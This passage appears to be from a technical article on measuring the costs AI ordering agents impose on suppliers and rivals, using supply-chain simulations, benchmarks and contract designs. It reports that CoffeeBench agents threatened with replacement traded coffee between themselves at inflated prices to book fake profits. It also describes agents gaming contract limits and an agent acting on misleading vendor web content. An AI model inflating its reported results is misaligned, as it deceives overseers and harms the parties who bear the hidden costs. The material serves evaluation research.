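5. Run the reference policy on every path. Then reset stock, backlog and goods in transit to their starting levels and run the agent on the same paths.
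6. Keep a separate cost account for each party, including overtime and idle capacity. Put a value on the stock and backlog left at the end, so that neither policy looks cheap because it postponed a cost.
7. Subtract one run from the other for each path. Report the averages of G, E and the net benefit, and the loss of the worst-off party, all with intervals.

Two runs that use the same saved demand path can still face different events. If a simulator takes all its random numbers from one sequence, a single extra order can shift every later draw, so the agent and the reference policy face different breakdowns. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tying each company's random events to its position in the market, so a replacement in that position faces the same events.

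In a hypothetical test, a wholesaler compares an agent with its planner on six demand paths. The other parties are a shop, a manufacturer and a second wholesaler that buys from the same manufacturer. On the first path, the wholesaler's costs are 104 a week under the planner and 90 under the agent, so its weekly saving, G, is 14.

| Demand path | G | Shop's added cost | Manufacturer's added cost | Second wholesaler's added cost | E | Net benefit |
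|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | −8 | 12 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 18 | −10 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | −7 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | −9 | 17 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 12 | −6 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 19 | −8 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| **Average** | **15** | **−8** | **13** | **3** | **8** | **7** |
| **95% interval** | **±3.4** | **±1.5** | **±3.4** | **±1.5** | **±1.3** | **±2.9** |

The half-width of each interval is 2.57 times the standard deviation of the six differences, divided by √6. The multiplier falls towards 1.96 as the number of paths grows. The interval for the net benefit has to come from its own column, because the gains and losses on a path are correlated.

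### How a total can hide one firm's loss

Someone who looked only at the chain's total cost would see a saving of 7 a week and might approve the agent, even though the manufacturer loses 13. Even E understates the losses, because the shop's saving of 8 offsets half of the 16 that the other two firms lose. The wholesaler's gain of 15 wouldn't be enough to fully compensate them both.

Picking out the worst-off party after the test can make a chance result look like a real loss. If an agent harms none of seven other firms and the firms' results are independent, there is still about a 16 per cent chance that at least one 95 per cent interval shows a loss. Wider intervals correct for this. With three other parties, the manufacturer's interval grows from ±3.4 to ±4.7, and its loss remains clear.

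*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) reports income separately for each firm in a simulated coffee supply chain. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade for 90 days, each trying to maximise its own net income. The model under test runs Roaster A, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms at a lower reasoning setting. The main score is Roaster A's income, but the paper also gives each firm's average income over three runs.

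| Net income, in thousands of dollars | Rule runs Roaster A | GPT-6 Astra runs it | Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs it | Sonnet minus rule | Sonnet minus Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer A | 2.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 | −0.2 | −6.2 |
| Farmer B | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| **Roaster A** | **3.2** | **14.4** | **15.9** | **+12.7** | **+1.5** |
| Roaster B | 10.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | −8.1 | −1.3 |
| Retailer A | 9.4 | 13.9 | 10.8 | +1.4 | −3.1 |
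| Retailer B | 7.4 | 12.1 | 12.0 | +4.6 | −0.1 |
| **All six firms** | **34.8** | **54.3** | **44.0** | **+9.2** | **−10.3** |

Replacing the rule with Sonnet raises the total by 9,200 dollars, although Roaster B loses 8,100. Compared with Astra, Sonnet gains 1,500 and the other five firms lose about 11,900. That gain has a standard error of about 2,100, so it may not be real.

Sugiura and colleagues describe Sonnet's lead as largely a transfer from its suppliers. Sonnet's offers for green coffee averaged 15 per cent below the farmers' asking price, compared with 2 to 9 per cent for the other models. Their description fits the comparison with Astra, in which the farmers lose 7,400. Compared with the rule, however, the farmers lose only 1,400, and the rival roaster loses the most.

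Agents can also distort the accounts. In a separate 30-day test, Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a net-income target of $8,000 and threatened to replace them if they missed it. Two GPT-6 Astra agents then each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. The exchange created nothing, but each agent booked a profit of almost $12,000 because the coffee it had bought stayed on its books at the inflated price. The agents made such trades in all three runs, but in only one of three when the rules required leftover stock to be written down to its market value.

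### What each design misses

No single simulation covers every way in which an agent can affect others.

| Design | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One agent among fixed partners | Tracing a cost to that agent | Partners' responses, such as higher prices |
| One agent among partners who adapt | The outcome after everyone has responded | Which response produced the outcome |
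| Several copies of the agent | Orders that bunch and errors that repeat | The effect of any one copy |
| Limited supplier capacity | Delays passed on to other buyers | Overtime costs, if the supplier can't buy overtime |
| Constant demand | Variation that comes from the agents | Forecasting |
| Stepped demand | Overreaction to a lasting change | Responses to everyday variation |
| Seasonal demand | Preparation for predictable peaks | The agent's own variation, unless the analyst removes the season |

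Fixed partners can make realistic human mistakes. In *Simpler is (Sometimes) Better*, Paine (2022) built a simulated chain from games that students and professionals played in 2021 and 2022, then compared ordering policies ranging from simple stock targets to neural networks. But fixed partners can't learn, whereas a real manufacturer would eventually change its shifts, raise its prices or drop a troublesome buyer.

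*CEO Arena* lets the other firms respond. Eight companies compete for the same customers over 500 simulated days, and each can change its prices, stock targets and budgets every seven days. Yan and colleagues run the market with eight language models, then replace one model with a fixed rule and repeat the run with the same random events. The score is each company's final cash and stock value minus its starting value. The table gives averages over three sets of random events. A fall in rivals' scores counts as an exported cost.

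| Model that replaces the rule | G, in thousands of dollars | E | Net benefit | Sets with a positive net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116.4 | −350.3 | 466.7 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 131.6 | 221.2 | −89.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23.3 | −133.6 | 156.9 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55.0 | 518.3 | −573.3 | 0 of 3 |

Sol gains more for its owner than Astra does, but Sol's rivals lose a total of $221,000, while Astra's rivals end up better off. Yan and colleagues suggest that Sol takes more customers from its rivals. When Astra is in the market, rivals cut their spending by more than they lose in revenue. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because all seven rivals adapt at once, so the experiment can't isolate any one response.

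The results here also depend on the reference policy. Using one set of random events, Yan and colleagues also compared the models with a company that never changes its initial settings. Astra's rivals gained 170,000 dollars relative to the active rule but lost 152,000 relative to this passive company. The net benefit kept its sign for seven of the eight models, while Qwen's changed from a gain of 102,000 dollars to a loss of 368,000.

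This E covers only competitors. The market's suppliers are part of the simulator and have no accounts, and buyers never compete for a supplier's scarce goods. The scores also leave out customers, who may benefit when companies undercut each other. The benchmark is a good model for replacing one firm at a time, but it can't detect the overtime bill in the opening example.

### Copies, capacity and demand

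Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that a single flaw can repeat itself in every copy of an agent, which makes failures happen together. Supply chains are sensitive to this because a supplier has to staff for the sum of its orders. If n buyers' orders have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of r, then:

variance of total orders = n × variance of one buyer's orders × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

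With 50 buyers, a correlation of r = 0.1 between their orders multiplies the variance of total orders by 5.9 and the standard deviation by 2.4. If orders are roughly normally distributed, the manufacturer's cost of variation also rises by a factor of 2.4. An experimenter can estimate r by giving the agent to one buyer, then to half of them, then to all.

A test with limited capacity needs at least one other buyer. Otherwise, late deliveries hurt only the agent's owner, and E looks smaller than it would in a real market. Testing several levels of spare capacity is also useful, because in Chen and Samroengraja's model, uneven orders did the most harm when the factory was neither nearly idle nor nearly full.

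Different demand patterns test different things. With constant demand, a fixed-target rule orders the same amount every week once its stock has settled, so any lasting variation comes from the agents. The beer game's single step in demand tests how an agent handles a lasting change, but a language model may well have read about this particular step during training, so a step of a different size in a different week is safer. Seasonal demand tests whether the agent prepares for peaks, and the supplier's account should then let capacity vary with the season.

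### Scoring an agent by its marginal contribution

Researchers who train teams of agents face a related problem. If every agent receives the team's total score as its reward, none can tell how much its own actions contributed. Difference rewards subtract what the team would have achieved without the agent. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines them as follows, with V here for the value of the whole system:

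difference reward = V(everyone's actions) − V(everyone's actions without this agent's contribution)

An action that raises the reward also raises the value of the whole system, and the subtraction removes much of the noise from other agents.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) replaces the agent's action with a default action instead of removing it, and notes that the choice of default can be problematic. In a supply chain, removal makes little sense, because no goods would get past the missing tier. The reference policy is a better default. If V is minus the system cost, the difference reward becomes:

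system cost under the reference policy − system cost under the agent = G − E

This is the net benefit from the protocol, except that the training formula holds the other agents' actions constant, while the protocol holds their rules constant and lets their orders change. The protocol suits supply chains better because much of the harm reaches the factory through the orders of the firms in between.

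In the coffee market, Sonnet's marginal contribution to the six firms' income depends heavily on the default. The contribution is $9,200 if the default is the rule, −$10,300 if it is Astra, and $29,400 if it is a roaster that does nothing. With the inactive roaster, the firms' total income without Sonnet is only $14,600.

Marginal contributions also don't sum to the total cost when agents interact. Suppose a supplier's extra overtime cost is 0 if neither of two wholesalers adopts the same ordering agent, 10 if one does and 50 if both do. With both agents in use, removing either one saves 40, so their contributions sum to 80 although the total cost is 50. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join, assigns 25 to each, but calculating it requires results for many combinations of agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization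 for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead removes one agent at a time, which needs far fewer evaluations.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, named after three economists, turns the same idea into a charge. Each party reports what every possible plan would cost it, and an organiser chooses the plan with the lowest total. Each party then pays for the harm that its own interests caused the others:

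payment = others' total cost under the chosen plan − others' lowest possible total cost

In this invented example, a wholesaler can order in three ways. The steady rule is the reference policy, and the payment column shows what the wholesaler would owe under each plan.

| Orders | Wholesaler's cost | Manufacturer's cost | Second wholesaler's cost | System cost | Difference reward | Payment | Wholesaler's cost plus payment |
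|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 120 | 60 | 280 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Moderate | 88 | 128 | 61 | 277 | 3 | 9 | 97 |
| Erratic | 80 | 165 | 75 | 320 | −40 | 60 | 140 |

The wholesaler's own costs are lowest with erratic orders. The organiser chooses moderate orders, which cost the other two firms 189. Steady orders would cost them 180, so the wholesaler owes 9. With this payment included, moderate orders are also the wholesaler's cheapest option. The other two firms owe nothing, because leaving out either one's costs would not change which plan is cheapest.

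The payments also remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the manufacturer claims that moderate orders cost it 135 when they actually cost it 128. The reported total becomes 284, so the organiser switches to steady orders. The manufacturer's actual cost drops to 120, but it now owes 11 for the harm to the two wholesalers. Its total cost is 131, compared with 128 if it had told the truth.

The scheme has practical weaknesses. Firms can collude on their reports, and the organiser can't simply give the money to the injured firms, because they would then gain by exaggerating their costs. Firms also may not know their costs for plans they have never tried. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, studies a case where the organiser must first learn which payments change an agent's behaviour before using them to improve the joint result. The difference reward is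 easier to use as a score, since a simulator already contains everyone's costs.

### How many runs a test needs

A difference of a few per cent is hard to detect when an agent's costs vary widely between runs. In the tests by Long and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's total cost had a mean of 3,927 and a standard deviation of 1,772. If a second agent varied as much and each had 30 runs:

standard error of the difference = 1,772 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 458

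A 95 per cent interval would extend about 900 either side of the estimate, so this test couldn't distinguish a 5 per cent saving, which is 196, from zero. A saving must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 33 per cent of the mean cost here, to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. Detecting a 5 per cent saving with the same probability would take about 1,280 runs of each agent.

Running both policies on the same demand paths helps when demand varies between runs. Split the variance of an agent's cost into a demand part and a decision part, as in the earlier analysis of orders. With n runs of each policy and one run per path:

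unpaired standard error = √(2 × (demand part + decision part) / n)

paired standard error = √((variance of the true difference between paths + 2 × decision part) / n)

The first term in the second formula is zero if the agent's average advantage is the same on every path. The table is based on this assumption and on standard deviations of 1,772 due to decisions and 2,000 (an invented figure) due to demand.

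| Runs of each policy | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, paired | Smallest saving a paired test can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 690 | 458 | 33% |
| 120 | 345 | 229 | 16% |
| 480 | 172 | 114 | 8% |
| 1,280 | 106 | 70 | 5% |

Pairing cuts the standard error by about a third, and quadrupling the number of runs halves it. But pairing can't remove the variation that comes from the policies' decisions, because the two policies make their random choices separately. Pairing would not help for GPT-5 mini. All 30 runs already used the same demand path, so none of the standard deviation of 1,772 came from demand.

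*CEO Arena* has the same problem. Yan and colleagues repeated one comparison three times with the same random market events. Replacing the rule with Sol changed DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by +$112,000, −$125,000 and −$207,000. Of the 56 effects of one model on another, only four had an average larger than their standard deviation across five comparisons. The researchers give no confidence intervals and say useful ones would require many more runs.

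More runs can be expensive. A 90-day run of *CoffeeBench* costs 124 dollars in model fees on average, so 1,280 runs of each of two agents would cost about 317,000 dollars. Some savings are possible:

- A fixed rule as the reference policy has no decision variance of its own. If the partners are also fixed rules, one reference run per path is enough. With an agent as variable as GPT-5 mini, the number of agent runs needed to detect a 5 per cent saving falls from 1,280 to about 640.
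- An agent that makes more consistent decisions needs fewer runs. After training, Qwen-3 4B's costs had a standard deviation of 13 per cent of their mean. Comparing two agents this consistent would take about 106 runs of each.
- For a given number of runs, it is better to use many demand paths once than a few paths repeatedly, apart from the repeats needed to separate the demand part from the decision part.

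Leaving out the most expensive runs also narrows the interval, but it changes what the average measures. A supplier has to pay for the occasional huge order, so those runs belong in the average.

### Testing an agent with real suppliers

A live trial can't run the same weeks twice, so it has to compare similar suppliers during the same period. Randomising by product can hide the exported cost completely, though companies might prefer it because they have many more products than suppliers. Suppose a manufacturer makes 40 products for a wholesaler, and an agent orders 20 of them. The agent's uneven orders overload the shared production line, and late deliveries rise from 5 to 9 per cent for all 40 products. Comparing the agent's 20 products with the other 20 shows no difference, because the agent has harmed both groups equally.

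The company should instead let the agent handle all orders to a randomly chosen set of suppliers and leave orders to the others with the planner. Suppliers that share a factory or a subcontractor should go into the same group.

Randomising by supplier makes the effective sample much smaller than the number of products. If each supplier provides m products and outcomes for products from the same supplier have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is the number of products divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 40 suppliers, 50 products each and a correlation of 0.2, 2,000 products provide as much information as 185 independent ones.

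Using records from before the trial can recover some precision. Suppose the outcome is overtime as a share of payroll, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between suppliers. With 20 suppliers in each group, the trial can reliably detect an increase of about 3.5 points. If last year's overtime has a correlation of 0.8 with this year's, adjusting for it lowers the detectable increase to about 2.1 points. A company with only five suppliers probably can't learn much from a randomised trial and would do better to combine a simulation with detailed records from each supplier.

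A company that intends to use the agent everywhere can randomise the starting dates instead. Each month, a few more suppliers switch to the agent, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The analysis should leave out the first weeks after each switch, because goods ordered under the old policy are still arriving. The excluded period should cover at least the lead time and the forecasting window.

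### Supplier records and substitutes for them

The main outcomes should be overtime hours, idle hours, emergency purchases of materials, and late deliveries to other customers, all taken from the suppliers' records. The buyer and suppliers need to agree on definitions before the trial starts. Suppliers may worry that the buyer will use their cost figures in price negotiations, so an independent analyst could collect the figures and report only the average difference between the groups.

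If suppliers won't share their records, the buyer has to rely on signs in its own data.

| Sign in the buyer's data | Cost it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Order variance, over the period for which the supplier plans shifts | Overtime and idle capacity | A supplier with many other customers may hardly notice it |
| Changes to orders after the supplier has started work | Rescheduling and wasted materials | A small change can cost more than a large one if it comes later |
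| Expedited shipments | Premium freight and overtime | The buyer may already pay for some of them |
| Cancelled or postponed orders | Surplus stock and unused capacity | The supplier may have expected them and waited |

None of these signs measures money, but the buyer can combine them with a range of plausible prices to estimate costs. In the earlier comparison of a planner and an agent, the wholesaler gained 16 a week, while the manufacturer's added cost ranged from 0 to 135, depending on the overtime premium. The wholesaler could conclude, without seeing the manufacturer's accounts, that the agent probably harmed the chain unless overtime was almost free or other customers' orders far outweighed its own. If even a few suppliers share their actual costs, the buyer can check whether these estimates are roughly right.

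### Guidance for agents that deal with other companies

Reid and colleagues' report, funded by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation controls every agent; in the second, several organisations share an agreed set of rules; and in the third, agents meet in an open environment without a central authority. The controls available to a single company weaken from each situation to the next.

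Reid and colleagues warn that companies can easily misjudge which situation they are in. An ordering agent may seem to be under one company's control because it deals with a salesperson, but the supplier may have started using an agent too. A trial should therefore record whether each supplier's replies come from a person or from software. If a supplier switches during the trial, the buyer's agent is no longer the only thing that has changed.

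The report recommends evaluating agents before deployment and continuously afterwards. It also recommends that agents exchange information in a fixed format instead of free text, which makes the exchanges easier to check and log. The advice on formats is for agents within one organisation, but it would also suit purchase orders. Every order could include a date, a quantity, a delivery week and a reference to any order it replaces, so that the buyer can count late changes reliably.

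To find out why an order went wrong, an investigator needs a record that links it to the information and permissions behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows misleading information on a vendor's web page. The vendor's page, the system that retrieved it, the model, the agent's authority to buy and the company's infrequent reviews all contribute to the harm, and dividing responsibility among them requires such a record for each order.

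A clerk who misreads the page places one bad order, but the agent repeats the mistake until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. In the book's example, the agent places forty orders before anyone looks. A company running a live trial should therefore check orders often and limit how much the agent can buy between checks.

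## Whether prices and contracts already make the buyer pay

If suppliers charge for the trouble that erratic orders cause, the buyer may not need to measure exported costs. A manufacturer that pays more overtime because of such orders will sooner or later raise its price. On this view, erratic ordering is a service the buyer pays for, like express delivery, and the buyer's accounts will eventually show whether it is worth the money.

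### A price that follows the orders

In *Inventory Policies and Information Sharing*, Caldentey, Giloni and Hurvich model one retailer and one supplier whose price is its average cost per unit plus a fixed percentage. The supplier always delivers on time, so it pays extra for rushed production when an order exceeds its stock. Unpredictable orders therefore raise its average cost, and the retailer pays more for every unit it buys.

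With this price, the order-up-to policy is no longer best for the retailer itself. When demand was independent from week to week, retailers using this policy had costs at least 5 per cent higher than retailers that shared their sales data and considered how their orders affected the price. The gap reached about 50 per cent when average demand was low relative to its variation.

The same logic applies to the earlier comparison of a planner and an agent, in which the wholesaler saved 16 a week and the manufacturer lost 92. The manufacturer's cost per unit rises from 4.25 to 4.44. If the manufacturer raises its price by the same amount, the wholesaler pays 92 more a week to save 16, and its accounts show a net loss of 76, the same as the chain's. If the manufacturer set its price at cost plus 50 per cent, as in some of Caldentey and colleagues' tests, the wholesaler would pay 138 more, and the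 manufacturer would profit from the disruption.

Firms seem to respond to the cost of volatility when they bear it themselves. *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* estimates that production of 162 car models would have been 22 per cent more variable on average if the manufacturers hadn't deliberately steadied it. A buyer would have a similar reason to smooth its orders if its purchase price closely tracked its order pattern.

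### When the supplier can't collect

A supplier can use prices to make the buyer pay for an added cost only if it can trace the cost to that buyer, change the price in time and get the buyer to accept it. Frequent model updates make each of these steps harder.

Tracing a change in the wholesaler's ordering takes a long record of orders. In the example, the standard deviation of orders rises from 57.7 to 100 units. To have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the change statistically, the manufacturer would need roughly 35 weeks of orders from before the change and 35 from after it. If the wholesaler updates its agent every three months, the agent's behaviour may have changed again two or three times by then. Confirming an increase of only a fifth in the standard deviation would take more than four years of orders from each side of the change.

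A manufacturer that can't trace the cost may spread it over all its customers. With ten equal customers and one price list, the wholesaler pays 9 of the 92 and still has a net gain of 7. The other nine pay the remaining 83.

If a contract fixes the price for a year, the wholesaler gains 832 and the manufacturer loses 4,784 before the price can change. The new price is then based on last year's agent. If an update has made orders steadier by then, the wholesaler's accounts will show higher purchase costs under the better agent, and the company might go back to the erratic one.

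A large buyer may also refuse the increase, especially if another supplier would accept the old price. It can argue that the latest update fixed the problem, and the supplier has no record of the new version's behavior with which to dispute this. An automated negotiator might recover the money for the buyer by negotiating later payment. Even if the price rises, a project team that reports only inventory cost will still report a gain of 16.

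### Smoothing, and who keeps the saving

Balakrishnan, Geunes and Pangburn (2004), in *Coordinating Supply Chains by Controlling Upstream Variability Propagation*, argue the opposite, that firms acting independently fail to weigh the burden their varying orders place on suppliers. Caldentey and colleagues are closer to this view than they seem, since they also say that these costs build up gradually and are harder to see and quantify than the cost of stock.

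Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that buyers order a weighted average of recent demand. Suppose customers usually buy 10 cases a week but buy 18 in one week. A buyer that orders the average of the last four weeks' demand orders 12 cases a week for four weeks. They also propose exponential smoothing, which is the order smoothing rule from earlier. With f = 0.4, the buyer orders 13.2 cases in the first week.

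If demand is independent from week to week, the four-week average and exponential smoothing both cut order variance to a quarter of demand variance. When goods arrive one week after ordering, the four-week average produces 20 per cent more inventory variance than exponential smoothing. But its orders are easier for the supplier to predict, because a busy week adds 2 cases to the first order after it, compared with 3.2 under exponential smoothing.

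Balakrishnan and colleagues use a distribution network for specialty appliances to show that smoothing can lower total inventory and transport costs. The saving depends on how variable demand is, how many products the network carries and how far it pools its stock.

Smoothing doesn't by itself divide this saving fairly. If the wholesaler went back from the agent to the planner's rule, its costs would rise by 16 and the manufacturer's would fall by 92. A payment from the manufacturer to the wholesaler of between 16 and 92 would leave both better off, but without one the wholesaler has no reason to switch.

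### The frontier between stock and predictable orders

Caldentey and colleagues also work out the best trade-offs a retailer can make between keeping its stock steady and placing orders its supplier can predict. Along this frontier, the retailer can improve one only by giving up some of the other. They measure predictability by the supplier's forecast error, because a supplier can prepare for a large order it expects.

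Under the best policies for independent demand and a one-week delivery time, the retailer orders a share s of any customer purchases above the average at once and the rest of the excess a week later. If s = 0.75 and customers buy 18 cases instead of the average 10, the retailer orders 16 cases that week and 12 the next.

At the end of any week, the retailer's stock is down by that week's excess and by the part of the previous week's excess that it ordered late. Therefore:

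inventory variance / demand variance = 1 + (1 − s)²

A supplier that sees the retailer's sales knows the late part in advance, so only the share s can surprise it. The table gives order variance in multiples of demand variance and the other figures in standard deviations of demand.

| s | Inventory variation | Order variance | Supplier's forecast error, sales shared | Supplier's forecast error, sales not shared |
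|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The top and bottom rows have the same order variance, but a supplier with sales data can predict orders fully in one case and not at all in the other.

Sharing sales data makes no difference when s is 0.5 or more, because the supplier can work out the sales from past orders. The supplier subtracts the late part of last week's excess from this week's order and divides the rest by s. Any error in its estimate for last week carries over to this week, multiplied by (1 − s)/s. This factor is less than 1 when s is above 0.5, so errors shrink each week, but when s is below 0.5 they grow and the supplier needs the sales data. A retailer that doesn't share its sales data can still make its orders almost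 perfectly predictable, but only by letting its inventory variance grow without limit.

Whether a retailer shares its sales data can make a very large difference to the supplier. In an example with persistent demand, the same ordering policy had a bullwhip ratio of 1.54 with or without sharing, but the variance of the supplier's forecast error was 0.07 with sharing and 3.0 without, in multiples of the unpredictable variance in demand. *Information Design and Sharing in Supply Chains*, which studies independent demand, shows that the value of sharing can grow without limit when the supplier's inventory costs dominate the total.

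Not every supplier can use advance notice, though. The manufacturer in the worked example makes goods to order, so it would pay the same overtime for an expected peak as for an unexpected one unless it could start production early. Order variance is the better measure for that manufacturer.

The frontier also assumes that orders depend only on demand. A language model may place different orders from the same sales data, so a supplier who sees that data can't fully predict the next order. Sharing the data can still help, because the randomness also makes it harder for the supplier to infer sales from orders. Caldentey and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues (2015), who found that sharing demand data is almost always valuable when planners deviate from a standard rule. After a model update, the supplier would still have to learn how the new version turns sales into orders.

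### Limits and rolling commitments

A contract can cap the change from one order to the next, and the agent then minimises its own inventory cost within the cap. Under a 20 per cent cap, for example, an agent that raises its order from 100 cases to 120 can cut the next one to 96, but an agent that cuts from 100 to 80 can then order at most 96. To reduce the risk of a shortage, an agent can therefore avoid large cuts to its orders. A cap set as a number of cases removes this asymmetry but, like the spending caps in the beer game experiments, it leaves customers waiting if it is set too low.

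A rolling-horizon flexibility contract covers forecasts as well as orders. The buyer commits to a quantity for each future period and may revise it only within limits that tighten as the period approaches. Bassok and Anupindi (2008), in *Analysis of Supply Contracts with Commitments and Flexibility*, give an example with limits of 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A buyer that has committed to 120 units may first revise that to between 96 and 144. If it chooses 110, its next revision must lie between 99 and 121, and if it then chooses 100, the final order must lie between 95 and 105.

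Because the limits compound, an agent that uses them fully can turn a commitment of 120 units into an order as small as 82 or as large as 166. The agent has to choose commitments as well as orders, and it can game the contract by committing to more than it expects to need. In Bassok and Anupindi's simulations, commitments were biased upward at every level of flexibility, because running short cost the buyer far more than holding stock.

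In the simulations, demand averaged 100 units per period with a standard deviation of 33. When the contract let the buyer revise by 15 per cent each time, the standard deviation of orders was about 20 per cent of the average order, compared with 33 per cent without a contract. The buyer's total cost rose by only 0.9 per cent.

The increase would be much larger for an agent scored on inventory cost. The total includes about $500 of purchases per period, while the cost of stock and backlog works out at about $9 without the contract. An extra 0.9 per cent of the total therefore raises the inventory cost by roughly half.

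A simpler contract lets the buyer revise each quantity only once, when it places the order. In one comparison with more variable demand, the buyer's costs were the same with a 17 per cent limit on revisions under this contract as with a 10 per cent limit under the rolling one. The supplier would probably prefer the simpler contract, because the standard deviation of orders was 12 per cent of the average order, compared with 20 per cent under the rolling contract.

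Suppliers could also sell flexibility for a fixed fee. With demand as above, the first 5 percentage points of flexibility were worth 1.07 per cent of the buyer's cost, and the next 5 only 0.43 per cent. But once the buyer has paid the fee, its agent has no reason to use less than the full range.

### A charge on order changes

A charge for each change gives the agent a reason to keep changes small, even when a limit allows larger ones. Suppose the manufacturer charges the wholesaler 2 for every unit by which an order differs from the previous week's. Raising an order from 500 units to 560 would add a charge of 120 to the inventory cost in the agent's score.

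Under the order smoothing rule, the change in the order is f times the difference between the latest demand and the previous order. These two are independent, so:

variance of the change / demand variance = f² × (1 + f / (2 − f)) = 2f² / (2 − f)

With normally distributed demand, the average size of a change is about 0.8 times its standard deviation. The table uses the earlier prices and a demand standard deviation of 100.

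| Per week | f = 1, no charge | f = 1, with charge | f = 1/3, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the order, in units | 113 | 113 | 29 |
| Wholesaler's inventory cost | 304 | 304 | 342 |
| Charge | 0 | 226 | 58 |
| **Wholesaler's total** | **304** | **530** | **400** |
| Manufacturer's cost of variation | 218 | 218 | 98 |
| **Manufacturer's cost minus the charge** | **218** | **−8** | **39** |
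| **Both firms** | **522** | **522** | **440** |

If the agent keeps its old behaviour, the charge only moves money between the firms. If the wholesaler retrains the agent on the new score, the agent's best choice is to correct about a third of the gap, which is close to the best rule for the chain. A charge of about 1.8 would make the agent's best choice match the chain's best rule exactly, but finding that figure requires knowing both firms' costs.

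The agent can reduce the charge without helping the manufacturer. Orders that alternate weekly between 400 and 600 units incur a charge of 400 a week. If the agent switches between those amounts only every 13 weeks, the charge averages 31 a week. A manufacturer that can't adjust its regular capacity loses 200 a week in both cases. The agent could also order a constant amount from this manufacturer and shift all the variation to another supplier whose contract has no such charge.

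### Side payments

The charge saves the supply chain as a whole 82 a week but costs the wholesaler 96, so the wholesaler would reject it without compensation. A fixed rebate of between 96 and 179 a week would leave both firms better off. Because the rebate doesn't depend on what the agent orders, it wouldn't change what the agent optimises.

This stops being true if the firms recalculate the rebate each year from the previous year's order variance, because a year of erratic orders would then earn the wholesaler a larger rebate the next year. If the firms instead use a bonus for each month in which every order stays within a set range, an agent that misses the range in the first week has no reason to be careful for the rest of the month. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment doesn't need a baseline of this kind, but it requires every firm to report its costs.

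### Payments to an agent that learns

The wholesaler could train its agent on shared costs, but a supplier can usually influence the agent only through the terms it offers. Helou studies how a harmed party, called the principal, can find the right payments while both sides are still learning. In each situation, the smallest payment that makes an agent choose an action is the value of its best alternative minus the value of that action. In the wholesaler's case, the smallest payment that would return the agent to the planner's rule is 16 a week.

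The principal doesn't know this figure, so it repeats an offer for a while, watches how often the agent accepts, and then halves the remaining range. A manufacturer willing to pay up to 92 might offer 46, then 23, then 11.5. If the agent refuses 11.5, the next offer is 17.25. Seven offers narrow the range to less than 1. In the second phase, the principal uses these estimates to choose which actions to pay for, and keeps learning which ones work best.

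Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best possible joint result tends to zero over time. The proof assumes that the agent's average loss from not choosing its own best policy, payments included, also tends to zero. This excludes an agent that keeps refusing good offers to get a better one. The proof also assumes that every situation comes up often enough for the principal to learn the right payment.

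Both assumptions are doubtful for an ordering agent. A language model that isn't retrained and doesn't see the payments in its instructions won't respond to them. Severe shortages are rare, so the manufacturer might never learn what would keep orders steady during one. Testing seven offers in turn, for ten weeks each, would take 70 weeks, and a model update during that time could make the earlier results useless.

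In Helou's simulation, an agent chooses between fast travel with heavy pollution, slower travel with less pollution, and a costly detour that reduces existing pollution. The principal bears the cost of pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour lowered pollution and raised the two parties' joint result. But Helou had set the subsidy in advance to cover the agent's cost, so the simulation doesn't test the search.

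### Lower total cost and a fair division

In Helou's model, the party that suffers the harm pays the party that causes it. This can lower total cost, even if it seems unfair. The table applies several arrangements to the wholesaler and manufacturer. "Erratic" refers to the agent's orders and "steadier" to the planner's.

| Orders and payment | Wholesaler's cost after payment | Manufacturer's cost after payment | Both firms |
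|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic, no payment | 304 | 218 | 522 |
| Erratic, wholesaler pays 92 | 396 | 126 | 522 |
| Steadier, no payment | 320 | 126 | 446 |
| Steadier, manufacturer pays 16 | 304 | 142 | 446 |
| Steadier, manufacturer pays 54 | 266 | 180 | 446 |

Full compensation for erratic orders protects the manufacturer but doesn't remove the waste of 76. The three arrangements with steadier orders are equally efficient and differ only in how they divide the cost. If the manufacturer has a right to steady orders, the wholesaler would have to pay at least 92 to order erratically, which is more than the 16 it would gain. The manufacturer has to pay for steadier orders if the wholesaler has a right to order as it likes.

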